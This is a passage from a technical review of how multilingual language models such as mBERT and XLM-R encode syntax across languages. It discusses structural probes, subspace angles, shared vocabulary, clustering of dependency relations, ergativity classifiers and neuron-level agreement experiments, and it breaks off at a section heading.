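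Chi and colleagues then asked whether languages with closer subspaces also transfer better. For each target language, they ranked the source languages by how well their probes transferred and again by how small the angle was. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.78 for UUAS and 0.82 for DSpr. (According to a caption in the appendix, they included each language in its own ranking, where it comes first on both lists by definition. If so, the correlations among the other languages would be about 0.71 and 0.76.)

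This is good evidence that transfer depends on overlap between subspaces. Overlap does not fully explain transfer, because the angle between the English and Arabic subspaces is the same in both directions, while the transfer scores differ by 18 points.

### Adjectives before and after the noun

A probe could transfer well simply because two languages use the same word order. Chi and colleagues tested for this with French adjectives, which can come before the noun ("une grande maison", a big house) or after it ("une maison blanche", a white house). They scored probes trained on languages that nearly always use one order, counting only the links between French nouns and adjectives.

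| Training languages | French adjective before noun | French adjective after noun |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective first (German, Chinese, Latvian, English, Finnish, Czech) | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Noun first (Farsi, Indonesian, Arabic) | 86.6% | 88.1% |

Probes do about two points better on adjectives after the noun than on adjectives before it, whichever order they were trained on. A probe trained on English, where "a house white" is ungrammatical, finds 89.8% of the links in phrases like "une maison blanche".

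However, this test is easier than it looks, because an adjective usually stands right next to its noun in either order. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes tend to link neighbouring words whether or not they are grammatically related, so a probe with this bias would do well on both orders without having learned anything general about adjectives. A stricter test would use a relation between words that are further apart, such as a verb and its object in languages with different basic orders.

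### The same shape in a different place

When a probe transfers well between two languages, the model must encode their syntax trees in overlapping directions. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because the model could encode both languages' trees in the same way but in different directions.

Suppose that hidden states have four dimensions, and that two languages both have a three-word sentence meaning "dogs chase cats". The model uses dimensions 1 and 2 for trees in language A, and dimensions 3 and 4 for trees in language B:

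| Word | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| chase | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| cats | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A probe trained on language A learns to keep the first two numbers and drop the others. In language A it finds squared distances of 1 between each noun and the verb, and 2 between the nouns, which match the tree. In language B it maps all three words to (0, 0), so every distance is zero and the tree has disappeared. (In a real model, the first two dimensions would hold other information about language B, and the probe would return distances unrelated to the tree.)

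Yet the three words form the same triangle in both languages. If we rotate the vectors of language B so that dimensions 3 and 4 take the places of 1 and 2, (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The probe from language A then predicts every distance correctly.

The principal angles in this example are both 90°. If language B's directions were tilted only 60° from language A's, language A's probe would measure each squared distance at a quarter of its true value, since cos² 60° = 0.25. Because every distance would shrink by the same factor, the shortest links would stay the same and the probe would still recover the tree perfectly. This helps explain why mBERT's subspaces can transfer fairly well at mean angles of 54° to 62°.

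The example also shows a weakness in the 88% figure. A probe that keeps all four dimensions works for both languages, even though the model uses separate dimensions for each. A probe trained on all 11 languages could likewise include directions that only one or two of them use. The 70% figure is safer because the probe was not trained on trees from the language it was tested on, so its training did not favor directions that only that language uses.

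### The orthogonal structural probe

The standard structural probe can't distinguish a difference in direction from a difference in shape, because *B* rotates and stretches the space in a single step. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) separates the rotation and the stretching into two steps.

Their derivation uses a standard result, the singular value decomposition, by which any matrix *B* is a product *U D V*ᵀ. Read from right to left, *V*ᵀ rotates the space, *D* stretches or shrinks each axis by its own factor, and *U* rotates the result. (Either rotation may include a reflection.) The last rotation can't change the distance between any two points, so *U* drops out of the probe's formula. The squared distance becomes

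‖*d* ⊙ *V*ᵀ(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

where *d*, the *scaling vector*, lists the stretching factors, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A zero in *d* deletes an axis. For mBERT, *V* is a 768 × 768 matrix and *d* has 768 entries. Training learns both, with a penalty that keeps *V* very close to a pure rotation.

The new probe can express the same distances as the old one, and it performed equally well on English BERT-large, with a DSpr. of 0.842 against 0.843. When Limisiewicz and Mareček left out the rotation and learned only the scaling vector, the score fell to 0.513. Evidently BERT does not store trees along its own coordinate axes, so a probe has to rotate the embeddings before scaling them.

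Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, applied the method to mBERT in nine languages. They used 4,000 sentences per language and compared three settings:

- **Nothing shared.** Each language has its own rotation and its own scaling vector.
- **Shared scaling.** Each language has its own rotation, but all of them use one scaling vector.
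- **Everything shared.** All the languages use one rotation and one scaling vector.

If languages encode trees in the same shape but along different directions, the second setting should match the first and the third should do worse. If they use the same directions, all three should score the same. The table shows DSpr. for the first setting and the change from it for the other two.

| Language | Nothing shared | Shared scaling | Everything shared |
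|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Finnish | 0.788 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| French | 0.856 | −0.002 | −0.006 |
| Slovene | 0.857 | +0.001 | −0.006 |
| Spanish | 0.858 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| Indonesian | 0.841 | −0.003 | −0.013 |
| Arabic | 0.838 | −0.001 | −0.027 |
| Basque | 0.769 | +0.001 | −0.032 |
| Chinese | 0.830 | 0.000 | −0.039 |
| Mean | 0.828 | 0.000 | −0.015 |

With one rotation per language, the loss is essentially zero for every language. When all the languages share the whole probe, there is no loss for English and Finnish, very little for the other European languages except Basque, and the most for Chinese, Basque and Arabic. Even the largest loss is modest, but the shared probe was trained on trees from all nine languages, as in the 88% setting of Chi and colleagues.

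Limisiewicz and Mareček take the results to suggest that the representations have the same shape across languages. A weaker conclusion, that the same list of stretching factors works for all nine languages, is closer to what the experiment tested.

Each language's rotation has almost 300,000 free parameters, which are fitted to that language's own trees, and the languages share only the 768 scaling factors. If mBERT had an entirely separate syntactic subspace for each language, the rotations could still find each one, and the loss would be close to zero as long as the subspaces were of similar size. The experiment also doesn't show that the rotation maps Chinese objects to the same place as English objects, since the probe only has to get distances right.

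A probe with a separate rotation for each language does worse than a fully shared one when the target language has few annotated sentences. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes on eight languages and tested them on a ninth, adding between 0 and 1,000 of its sentences to the training data. They measured the percentage of words for which the probe found the correct head. For Chinese, with no annotated sentences to fit the rotation to, the probe with separate rotations scored 34% and the shared probe scored 53%. With 100 Chinese sentences, the scores were 50% and 54%. With 1,000, the probe with separate rotations did better, by 61% to 57%.

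They also found that a language's loss from sharing everything was more closely related to how much its grammar differs from English grammar than to the size of its Wikipedia. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four decoders, found by intervening on their hidden states.

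Dependency trees seem to be more uniform across languages than word meanings are. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the same probes to predict a word's depth in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific ("animal", "dog", "poodle"). Sharing all probe parameters across languages lowered the correlation between predicted and actual depth by 0.079 on average, and by 0.305 for Arabic. For depth in the dependency tree, the average drop was 0.016.

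### Rotations learned from translations

Rotations learned without syntax trees are better evidence of a common shape. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained a separate BERT model for each language, so the models shared no weights and would not be expected to use the same directions. They then matched words with their translations in 10,000 translated sentences and calculated the rotation that brought the matching hidden states as close together as possible.

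To test the result on grammar, Wu and colleagues trained a parser on English trees, using hidden states from the English model. They then ran sentences in another language through that language's own model, rotated the hidden states into the English space, and gave them to the English parser. The parser worked reasonably well, and best with hidden states from the middle layers, but usually less well than when a single model had learned both languages. This gap was smaller for parsing than for recognising names, and they suggest that syntax may be easier to align with a simple rotation.

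Here the rotation comes from translations, so it can't have been fitted to the trees the parser has to find. The parser is a small neural network rather than a linear probe, but it learned only from English, so it could work on the other language only if the rotation put that language's words in roughly the right places. Separately trained models therefore develop somewhat similar shapes. A model trained on both languages together can also make those shapes overlap.

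### Shared and language-specific axes in XLM-R

A language's hidden states can be rotated relative to another's, and they can also all be shifted by the same vector, as Libovický and colleagues hypothesized for mBERT. A structural probe cannot detect this shift because it subtracts one word's vector from another's, which cancels anything added to both.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied the whole representation space of XLM-R, not only its syntactic part. XLM-R is an encoder trained on 100 languages, of which they covered 88. They defined a subspace for each language by its average hidden state and the directions in which its hidden states varied most, typically 335 of the 768 dimensions. Projecting one language's hidden states onto another's subspace made XLM-R much worse at filling in masked words. The damage in the middle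 layers was only moderate when they first shifted the second subspace to the first language's average, which showed that the languages varied in similar directions around different averages.

The differences between centres largely encode vocabulary. Shifting hidden states from one language's centre to another's, and fitting them to the second language's subspace, raised the second language's share of predicted tokens from 10% to 47%. Along other axes, a hidden state's position depended on the word's part of speech or its place in the text, and hardly at all on the language. Chang and colleagues conclude that languages do not directly occupy one shared subspace. The common structure appears only when the hidden states are projected onto particular axes, as Chi and colleagues had done for syntax trees. More than half of the 88 languages were Indo-European, so the results may overstate their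 similarity.

### Shared vocabulary

Transfer might instead result from the word pieces that mBERT's languages share, which could pull the languages' representations together. Pires and colleagues raised this question in 2019. They found that an English-only BERT's success at recognising names in other languages depended directly on the overlap in word pieces and was close to zero for languages in other scripts. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out vocabulary overlap as the cause for every pair of languages, although they found some transfer between pairs with very little overlap.

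Their pairwise scores give some reason to doubt that overlap is the main factor. Arabic and Farsi use nearly the same script, and Farsi has borrowed many Arabic words. Yet the Czech, French, Spanish, German, English and Indonesian probes all do better on Arabic than the Farsi probe does. The Arabic probe recovers 51.7% of Farsi links, slightly fewer than a chain does.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, directly tested whether transfer between languages depends on shared vocabulary. They trained BERT models on two languages at a time, and for some models they replaced English with "Fake-English", made by shifting every character's code number by a large constant. Fake-English has the same sentences as English but shares no characters with any other language. They fine-tuned each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested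 it in the second language. Removing the overlap lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi, and from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian.

Word order mattered much more. When K and colleagues scrambled the words of both languages during pretraining, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6% to 43.1%, with chance at 33%. Deeper models also transferred better. With the number of parameters roughly constant, the gap between Fake-English and Russian narrowed from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3 points with 24.

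Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment that included dependency parsing, which is closer to what a structural probe measures. They put a language label on every vocabulary entry so that English shared none with the other language. A parser fine-tuned on English then scored less than a point lower on average in French, Russian and Chinese. They also gave each language its own copy of some of the model's eight layers. Separating the first three layers lowered the score by 2.8 points, and separating the first six lowered it by 17.8. With separate token vectors as well, parsing collapsed, and the score for Russian fell from 56.6 to 6.4. They conclude that shared parameters matter most. They suggest that representations of different languages naturally have similar shapes, and that a model with limited capacity aligns them to save space.

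More recent work on decoders contradicts part of this. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small decoders on English paired with one of six other languages, varying which tokens the two languages shared. They then fine-tuned the models on the same kind of inference task in English. The table gives accuracy in the other language, where guessing would again score about 33%.

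| Language | All natural overlap | Only tokens with similar meanings | Only tokens with different meanings | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |

Without shared tokens, transfer almost vanishes, while accuracy in English hardly changes. Any shared tokens restore much of the transfer, even those whose meanings differ, such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. For Chinese and Arabic, shared tokens help considerably more when they have the same meaning in both languages.

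*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that the frequency of shared tokens matters more than their number. Its experiment treated two copies of English as different languages by giving each its own tokens. Merging the most frequent 2% of tokens raised the paper's measure of generalisation between the copies to 59.9%, and merging 64% raised it to 89.0%. Merging 8% of the vocabulary gave 66.9% when those tokens made up 69% of running text, but 51.7% when they made up 47%.

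Kallini and colleagues found a large effect where the two earlier studies found almost none, and the reason is unclear. They trained decoders, and the earlier studies trained masked encoders, but the data, tokenisation and length of training also differed. Kallini and colleagues mention that longer training or a different model size might change their results. Masked training could also matter, because the mask token appears in both languages' text even when the languages share no words, and it may serve as an anchor.

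The earlier studies are a closer comparison for mBERT, since they used the same kind of model and one of them measured parsing. Their results make it unlikely that word pieces shared between languages account for most of the transfer between syntactic subspaces. Even if shared pieces did help align the languages during training, that would explain how the overlap arose, but the probes would still recover trees from different languages using partly the same directions.

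## Grammatical relations inside the shared subspace

A structural probe learns from trees whose links are not labelled as subjects, objects or other relations. Chi and colleagues examined whether the subspace it finds still separates these relations, and whether it does so in the same way across languages.

### Difference vectors

For each link in a treebank, they subtracted the dependent's hidden state from the head's and multiplied the result by the probe's matrix:

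*v* = *B*(*h*_head − *h*_dependent)

In the earlier example of "dogs chase cats", *B* mapped "dogs" to (1, 0), "chase" to (0, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1). The difference vector is then (−1, 0) for the subject link and (0, −1) for the object link.

Training pushes the squared length of every such vector towards 1, because a head and its dependent are one link apart, but it leaves the direction largely free. Suppose that for "birds eat seeds", *B* gave (0, 1) for "birds", (0, 0) for "eat" and (1, 0) for "seeds". The loss would again be zero, but the subject's vector would now point in the same direction as the object's vector in the first sentence. So if subjects from thousands of sentences have similar difference vectors, the similarity probably comes from mBERT, because the probe's training does not require it.

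Training the probe restricts the directions of links within a sentence. Squared distances match a tree exactly only when its links are perpendicular to one another, so a well-fitted probe makes the links from a verb to its subject and object perpendicular, which may help to separate the two relations. But training does not favor the same direction for subject links in different sentences, let alone different languages.

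### Comparing the clusters with UD

Chi and colleagues used a probe with only 32 rows here, to filter out more non-syntactic information. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which arranges points on a flat page so that close neighbours in the original space stay close.

One plot shows English and French links in a subspace learned from English trees. Another shows Spanish links in a subspace learned from the other ten languages, and a third shows 100,000 links from all 11 languages in a subspace learned from all of them. The links form clusters in each plot, and links with the same UD label usually share a cluster whatever their language. The match with UD is not exact, as the third plot shows:

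| Words | UD relation | Clusters in mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects and direct objects | Two relations | Two clusters |
| Indirect objects | A separate relation | With direct objects |
| Adjectives | One relation | Split by position before or after the noun |
| Determiners | One relation | Split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives |
| Negation words such as "not" | Grouped with other adverbs | A separate cluster |
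| Adjuncts, such as "in the garden" | One relation | With subjects near the start of a sentence, otherwise with objects |
| "Who" in "the man who is hungry" and "that" in "I know that she saw me" | Two relations | One cluster |
| Empty subjects, as in "it is cold" | A separate relation | A separate cluster |

Some of these differences reflect reasonable alternatives to UD. For example, the first version of UD had a separate relation for negation, which the second version dropped. But few linguists would class an adjunct as more like a subject because it comes early in the sentence. Definite articles at the start of a sentence also cluster separately from other definite articles. The subspace evidently still contains information about word order.

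The split between adjectives also qualifies an earlier result. Probes trained on languages with one adjective order found French adjective links about equally well whether the adjective came before or after the noun, so order hardly affects the length of the difference vector, though it does affect the direction.

### How reliable the plots are

t-SNE plots are easy to over-read. The method preserves neighbourhoods at the expense of larger distances, so the size of a cluster or the gap between two clusters may mean little, and an unsuitable setting can produce clumps that are not in the data. Chi and colleagues repeated the English and French plot with four values of the main setting, which controls roughly how many neighbours count for each point. The clusters appeared every time.

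They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. A two-dimensional PCA plot of the same 32-dimensional vectors showed no clear pattern. This suggests that the largest differences between the vectors have little to do with grammatical relations. The vectors could still form clusters, because a two-dimensional projection can't separate a dozen relations that each have their own direction.

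In another check, they used PCA instead of the probe to reduce the differences between hidden states to 32 dimensions, then applied t-SNE as before. The main clusters remained, but subjects now overlapped with objects. Adjectives that follow the noun had formed one cluster with the probe but now split into several, each mostly from one language. The probe's subspace therefore seems to bring languages closer together than a general-purpose reduction does. With an untrained mBERT, the clusters formed around individual words, such as English "for" and French "pour", and overlapped little between languages.

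All of these comparisons with UD were by eye. Chi and colleagues acknowledged this and left measuring the agreement to later work.

### Measuring the agreement

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, measured something similar in English-only models at about the same time. They trained a small network to tell linked pairs of words from unlinked ones, and to sort the linked pairs into up to 32 classes that weren't defined in advance. As with a structural probe, the training used no relation labels.

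They then compared its classes with UD's. For each link, precision is the share of links in its class that have the same UD label, and recall is the share of links with its label that are in the same class. The score combining the two, from 0 to 1, was 0.19 for BERT-large. Putting every link into a single class would score 0.11, and a classifier trained on UD labels scored 0.84. The network's classes tended to group subjects, objects and other arguments of the verb together, and to separate a noun's modifiers by whether they came before or after it, much like the adjective clusters in mBERT.

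This agreement is far weaker than the plots for mBERT suggest. Michael and colleagues say their test can easily miss structure that is present, so the low score doesn't show that BERT lacks UD's relations. It does suggest that other ways of grouping the links are at least as easy to find. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, found a similar mismatch in BERT's attention, where the relations that individual components encode often don't match UD's one-to-one.

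Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, tested direction in English by measuring how often two links with the same relation were closer in direction than two links with different relations. Chance would give 50%. The rate was 80% for plain differences between hidden states, but only 74% after projection by a structural probe. Their polar probe, which learns from labels to make links of the same type parallel, reached 95%. It stayed at 50% on an untrained model, so the labels alone could not produce the result. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) extends the method from grammar to relations of meaning between entities.

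Direction does carry information about the type of link, but a structural probe doesn't necessarily make it clearer, even though the probe's subspace gave cleaner clusters than PCA in the plots. The two tests measure different things. If a relation forms two tight clusters that point in different directions, as adjectives do in mBERT, it looks orderly in a t-SNE plot but scores badly when all its links are compared with each other.

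Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that plain differences do well partly because words with the same part of speech lie close together. A determiner link always joins a determiner to a noun, so a model could represent it consistently without representing the relation itself. Many of the clusters in mBERT could arise this way. Subjects and objects are a better test because both relations typically join a noun to a verb, so part of speech alone usually can't distinguish them.

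### Relations in 24 languages

Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, took difference vectors from mBERT's seventh layer in 24 languages, without multiplying them by a probe's matrix. For each language, they trained a linear classifier to identify the UD relation from the vector. It correctly labeled 88% of links in English and 83% in Arabic, compared with 70% and 59% for an untrained mBERT. Accuracy ranged from 71% in Vietnamese to 92.5% in Portuguese. A linear classifier can therefore identify most relations from these vectors. Because it was trained on labeled relations, its accuracy doesn't show that the relations form clusters by themselves.

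Xu and colleagues then measured how differently mBERT represents grammatical relations in each pair of languages. Their measure is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one language's labelled vectors into the other's. For the 19 languages with available data, they compared this measure with a distance that linguists had calculated from yes-or-no grammatical properties. The Spearman correlation was 0.80, and they conclude that the way mBERT represents differences between languages is highly consistent with formal syntax.

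The baselines weaken that conclusion. The correlation was 0.72 for mBERT's starting vectors and 0.68 for the untrained model, so most of the agreement was present before mBERT's trained layers processed the sentence. Similar languages often share vocabulary and use similar mixes of relations, which could explain some of the agreement.

The measure was more informative about transfer. When a parser fine-tuned on one language was tested on another, its accuracy fell more for pairs of languages that were further apart in mBERT. This correlation was clearly stronger than those for the two baselines, which were 0.51 and 0.45. Xu and colleagues could also predict most of the variation in the distances from 116 grammatical features of the languages. Word-order features mattered most, which fits the influence of word order on the clusters.

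Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) reached a related result in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*. Their probe uses one matrix to find the links between words, as a structural probe does, and another to read the relation label from each word's hidden state. They trained it on mBERT separately for each of 13 languages and calculated the angles between the languages' subspaces. The angles between label subspaces predicted how well a full parser would transfer between languages slightly better than the angles between structural subspaces did (correlations of 0.73 and 0.68).

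These results don't establish that English and Chinese objects are in corresponding places. Limisiewicz and Mareček fitted a separate rotation for each language and compared only distances within trees, so their result left this open. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested it more directly in mBERT, using 43 languages, in *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?* (2023). For each language, they learned a linear map that grouped examples of the same relation, and averaged each group to get a *prototype*. They then compared the arrangement of the prototypes between languages.

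If the prototypes for subject, object and determiner form similar triangles in English and Chinese, a rotation can place each Chinese prototype near its English counterpart. Xu and colleagues found that such rotations aligned the prototypes significantly better than when they shuffled one language's prototypes, which would pair the Chinese object with the English determiner, for example. This is better evidence for a common arrangement of relations than matching tree distances, because the rotation has to match each relation with the same relation in the other language.

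However, they describe the correspondence as "not well aligned" in the model as it stands. The relations are arranged similarly across languages, but often in somewhat different directions, as with the tree distances. The maps were also trained on UD labels in every language, so some of the similarity may come from the labels, which group words by the same scheme.

### Transitive and intransitive subjects

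UD uses the label "subject" for the man both in "the man saw the boy" and in "the man has arrived". Not all languages treat the two alike. Linguists distinguish three roles:

- The *transitive subject* is the subject of a verb that has an object, such as "the man" in "the man saw the boy".
- The *transitive object* is that object, "the boy".
- The *intransitive subject* is the subject of a verb without an object, such as "the man" in "the man has arrived".

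A *nominative* language marks intransitive subjects like transitive subjects. English does this with its pronouns. An *ergative* language, such as Basque, marks intransitive subjects like objects:

| Role of the man | English | Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive subject | **He** saw the boy | **Gizonak** mutila ikusi du |
| Intransitive subject | **He** has arrived | **Gizona** etorri da |
| Transitive object | The boy saw **him** | Mutilak **gizona** ikusi du |

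The Basque word for "the man" ends in *-ak* when it is a transitive subject and in *-a* when it is an intransitive subject or an object. However, *-ak* also marks plural objects and plural intransitive subjects (*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, 2018). Hindi and Urdu are *split-ergative*, meaning they follow the ergative pattern only in some constructions.

Both systems distinguish the subject of a transitive sentence from its object, so only intransitive subjects show which system a language uses. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) therefore trained classifiers on nouns from transitive sentences and tested how the classifiers labelled intransitive subjects, a role absent from their training data.

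The experiment covered 24 languages. For each one, the team took mBERT's hidden states for 1,012 transitive subjects and 1,012 transitive objects from UD treebanks. They chose this number to fit the Basque treebank, because they wanted the same amount of data for every language and had few ergative languages to choose from. They used common and proper nouns but not pronouns, and set aside the subjects of passive verbs for a separate test.

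Each classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Its input was a noun's full 768-dimensional hidden state, not a projection into the syntactic subspace, and it classified the noun as a transitive subject or a transitive object. There were 312 classifiers, one for each pairing of a language with one of 13 sets of vectors (the starting vectors and those from the 12 layers).

### Transfer of subjecthood

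The classifiers did best on layers 7 to 10, where accuracy exceeded 90% in most languages. Papadimitriou and colleagues then tested each classifier on the other languages without further training. At layer 10, accuracy averaged 82.6% across all language pairs and exceeded 90% for several. Transfer to or from English was not unusually accurate, despite English's large share of mBERT's training text.

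These effects are large for a classifier trained on only one language, and they show that mBERT's hidden states distinguish subjects from objects in a similar way across languages. They don't show that the distinction lies along a single direction or in a linear subspace, because the classifier is a two-layer network, which can draw a curved boundary between the two classes. The team did not report how well a linear classifier would transfer. The structural probe and the classifiers of Xu and colleagues are linear, so their results are more direct evidence about subspaces.

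The classifiers usually labelled intransitive subjects as subjects, as a nominative system would. Classifiers trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu were more likely to label them as objects, but they did not follow a fully ergative system, which would group nearly all intransitive subjects with objects.

In Basque, this result may arise simply because intransitive subjects have the same ending as objects and the classifier reacts to that ending. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore also tested the classifiers on other languages, whose nouns lack Basque endings. Classifiers trained on the three ergative or split-ergative languages were again more likely to label an intransitive subject as an object. In a statistical model of the results, training on these languages lowered the probability of the subject label by about 0.11.

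This result is intriguing because it suggests that a property of a whole grammar affects the hidden states of nouns even in sentences that do not display it. But the evidence is thin. It comes from only three languages, two of which, Hindi and Urdu, are very closely related, and the effect barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Classifiers trained on Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, also had a weaker tendency to group intransitive subjects with transitive ones. Basque was one of the harder languages to train on, and a less accurate classifier would make less certain predictions about every role.

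### Animacy, case and passive voice

Papadimitriou and colleagues also examined which nouns the classifiers considered most subject-like. Three properties affected the answer apart from the noun's role:

- **Animacy.** Nouns for people and animals were more likely to be labelled as subjects than nouns for things. The difference was about 16 percentage points after allowing for role.
- **Case.** Nouns in the nominative or ergative case were about 15 points more likely to be labelled as subjects than nouns in other cases, again after allowing for role.
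- **Passive voice.** In "the lawyer was chased by a cat", "the lawyer" is the grammatical subject but does not do the chasing. The classifiers were undecided about such nouns, even in layers where they separated ordinary subjects from objects well.

They interpret this as evidence that mBERT represents subjecthood as a matter of degree that depends partly on meaning. Some linguists hold a similar view of human languages, in which a typical subject is both the doer of the action and the topic of the sentence, and other subjects are less typical.

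Another possible explanation is that the classifier relies partly on animacy, since subjects are animate more often than objects are. It could learn to do this from the training data even if mBERT stored animacy and grammatical role separately. This resembles Maudslay and Cotterell's objection to syntactic probes. Animacy would also carry over to other languages, so some of the 82.6% may reflect shared meanings rather than shared grammar. Role still mattered when animacy was held constant, but the team did not report how well a classifier could do from animacy alone. Training on equal numbers of animate subjects and animate objects would be a better test.

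### Choosing case endings in Georgian

mBERT may be unable to use an ergative system correctly even though its hidden states carry a trace of ergativity. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) tested this in Georgian, which is split-ergative. The word for "child" is *bavshvi* in "the child draws a picture" but takes the ergative form *bavshvma* in "the child drew a picture".

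Researchers hid a noun in each of 370 Georgian sentences and compared the probabilities that models gave to its nominative, ergative and dative forms. mBERT preferred the correct form in 92% to 100% of sentences that required the nominative, depending on the construction, but in only 8% of those that required the ergative, well below the 33% expected from guessing. A BERT model trained only on Georgian preferred the correct form in 40% of the ergative sentences.

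mBERT seems to rely heavily on the nominative as a default. The ergative is rare in Georgian text, with 475 examples in the treebank that Gallagher and Heyer used, compared with 11,438 for the nominative. Lack of data probably explains part of the failure. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) includes comparable tests of split ergativity in Hindi, verb agreement in Basque and noun classes in Swahili. According to Gallagher and Heyer, models did best there on Hindi, and their performance followed how much of each language they had seen in training.

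## Changing grammatical number in one language with a direction found in another

Probes can recover partly shared grammatical structure from mBERT's hidden states, but Chi and colleagues could not tell whether mBERT uses that structure to fill in a word. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden states. They can also find what controls a grammatical choice in one language and test whether it controls the same choice in another.

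An experiment on English-only BERT models shows why it matters to test this separately. In "the skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should be "is", to agree with "skater". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, and obtained eight directions. They trained on past-tense sentences so that the directions would be unlikely to capture number. They then shifted the missing verb's hidden state along these directions, as if the verb were inside the clause. A model that uses clause boundaries correctly should now give more probability to "are", which agrees with "officers".

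The classifiers could detect the boundaries in every layer, but only shifts to the hidden state in the middle layers affected the verb as English grammar predicts. In the other layers, the classifiers detected information that BERT did not use in this way.

### Single neurons in mBERT and XGLM

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, changed one neuron at a time in mBERT and in XGLM, a multilingual decoder with 564 million parameters. They treat each entry of mBERT's 768-number vectors as a neuron, which gives 9,984 neurons across the embedding layer and the 12 layers after it.

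Take the sentence "the doctor near the cars ___ it". Let *y* be the probability of "observe" divided by the probability of "observes". If the model handles agreement correctly, *y* is below 1. With "the doctors near the cars", it should be above 1. To measure one neuron's contribution, Mueller and colleagues ran the model on the singular sentence but gave that neuron the value it has in the plural sentence. The neuron's *indirect effect* is the relative change in *y*, averaged over many sentences:

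(*y* after the change / *y* before the change) − 1

If *y* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. An effect near zero means the neuron contributes little to agreement, and a negative effect means it favours the wrong verb.

The test sentences were in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. The verb came right after the subject in some sentences and after an intervening prepositional phrase or relative clause in others. For each construction in each language, Mueller and colleagues picked the 30 neurons with the largest effects and counted how many appeared on more than one list. They compared English with French, German and Dutch this way.

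Within English, the lists of neurons for different constructions overlapped considerably in both models. They hardly overlapped with the lists for common word pairs such as "police officer", so these neurons do more than track which words often occur together.

In XGLM, the overlap in top neurons between languages was above chance for every construction. It was no higher when the two languages' sentences had the same construction than when they had different ones, which suggests that some neurons are used for agreement in general. In mBERT, overlap was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences in which something separated the subject from the verb. Even in XGLM, most of the top neurons were specific to one language.

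This need not conflict with a syntactic subspace that languages share, because two languages can have nearly the same direction without having the same top neurons. Suppose hidden states have four entries, and the direction for number is (0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49) in English and (0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51) in French. The two directions are about 2° apart, so either would work well in both languages. But the top two neurons are the first and third in English, and the second and fourth in French.

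Something like this could be happening in mBERT. For English sentences with the verb right after the subject, the effect was largest when Mueller and colleagues changed almost 900 neurons (8.7%) together, so a list of 30 leaves most of them out. They acknowledge that the model probably encodes agreement in sets of neurons, and that studying neurons one by one can oversimplify how the model does so.

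The lists also depend on the words in the test sentences. When Mueller and colleagues replaced their English nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the lists changed noticeably, especially in mBERT. Because French and English sentences contain different words, some of the mismatch between the languages may come from vocabulary rather than grammar.

Neither point fully explains why mBERT shared fewer neurons than XGLM. If spreading agreement over many neurons hides overlap, it should hide more in XGLM, which usually needed more neurons to produce the largest effect (37.5% in Dutch, compared with 2.9% in mBERT). Mueller and colleagues suggest that training a model to fill in masked words may lead to different representations of sentence structure than training it to predict the next word. mBERT is also hard to test because changing the subject's number often had little overall effect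 on its choice of verb. Some sets of neurons pushed strongly towards the correct verb, but many others pushed weakly against it.

The languages and words chosen also limit the result. Every subject and verb had to be a single token, which restricted the study to very common words in languages with plenty of training text. The models may handle agreement differently when the plural ending is a separate token. But four of the five languages are related, so shared neurons should have been relatively easy to find.

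The low overlap in mBERT is therefore compatible with a shared subspace, especially since Chi and colleagues looked for distances in a syntax tree rather than for number. But the low overlap is no evidence that mBERT uses such a subspace. Later studies have intervened on whole directions, mostly in decoder models.

### A number direction in English and Spanish

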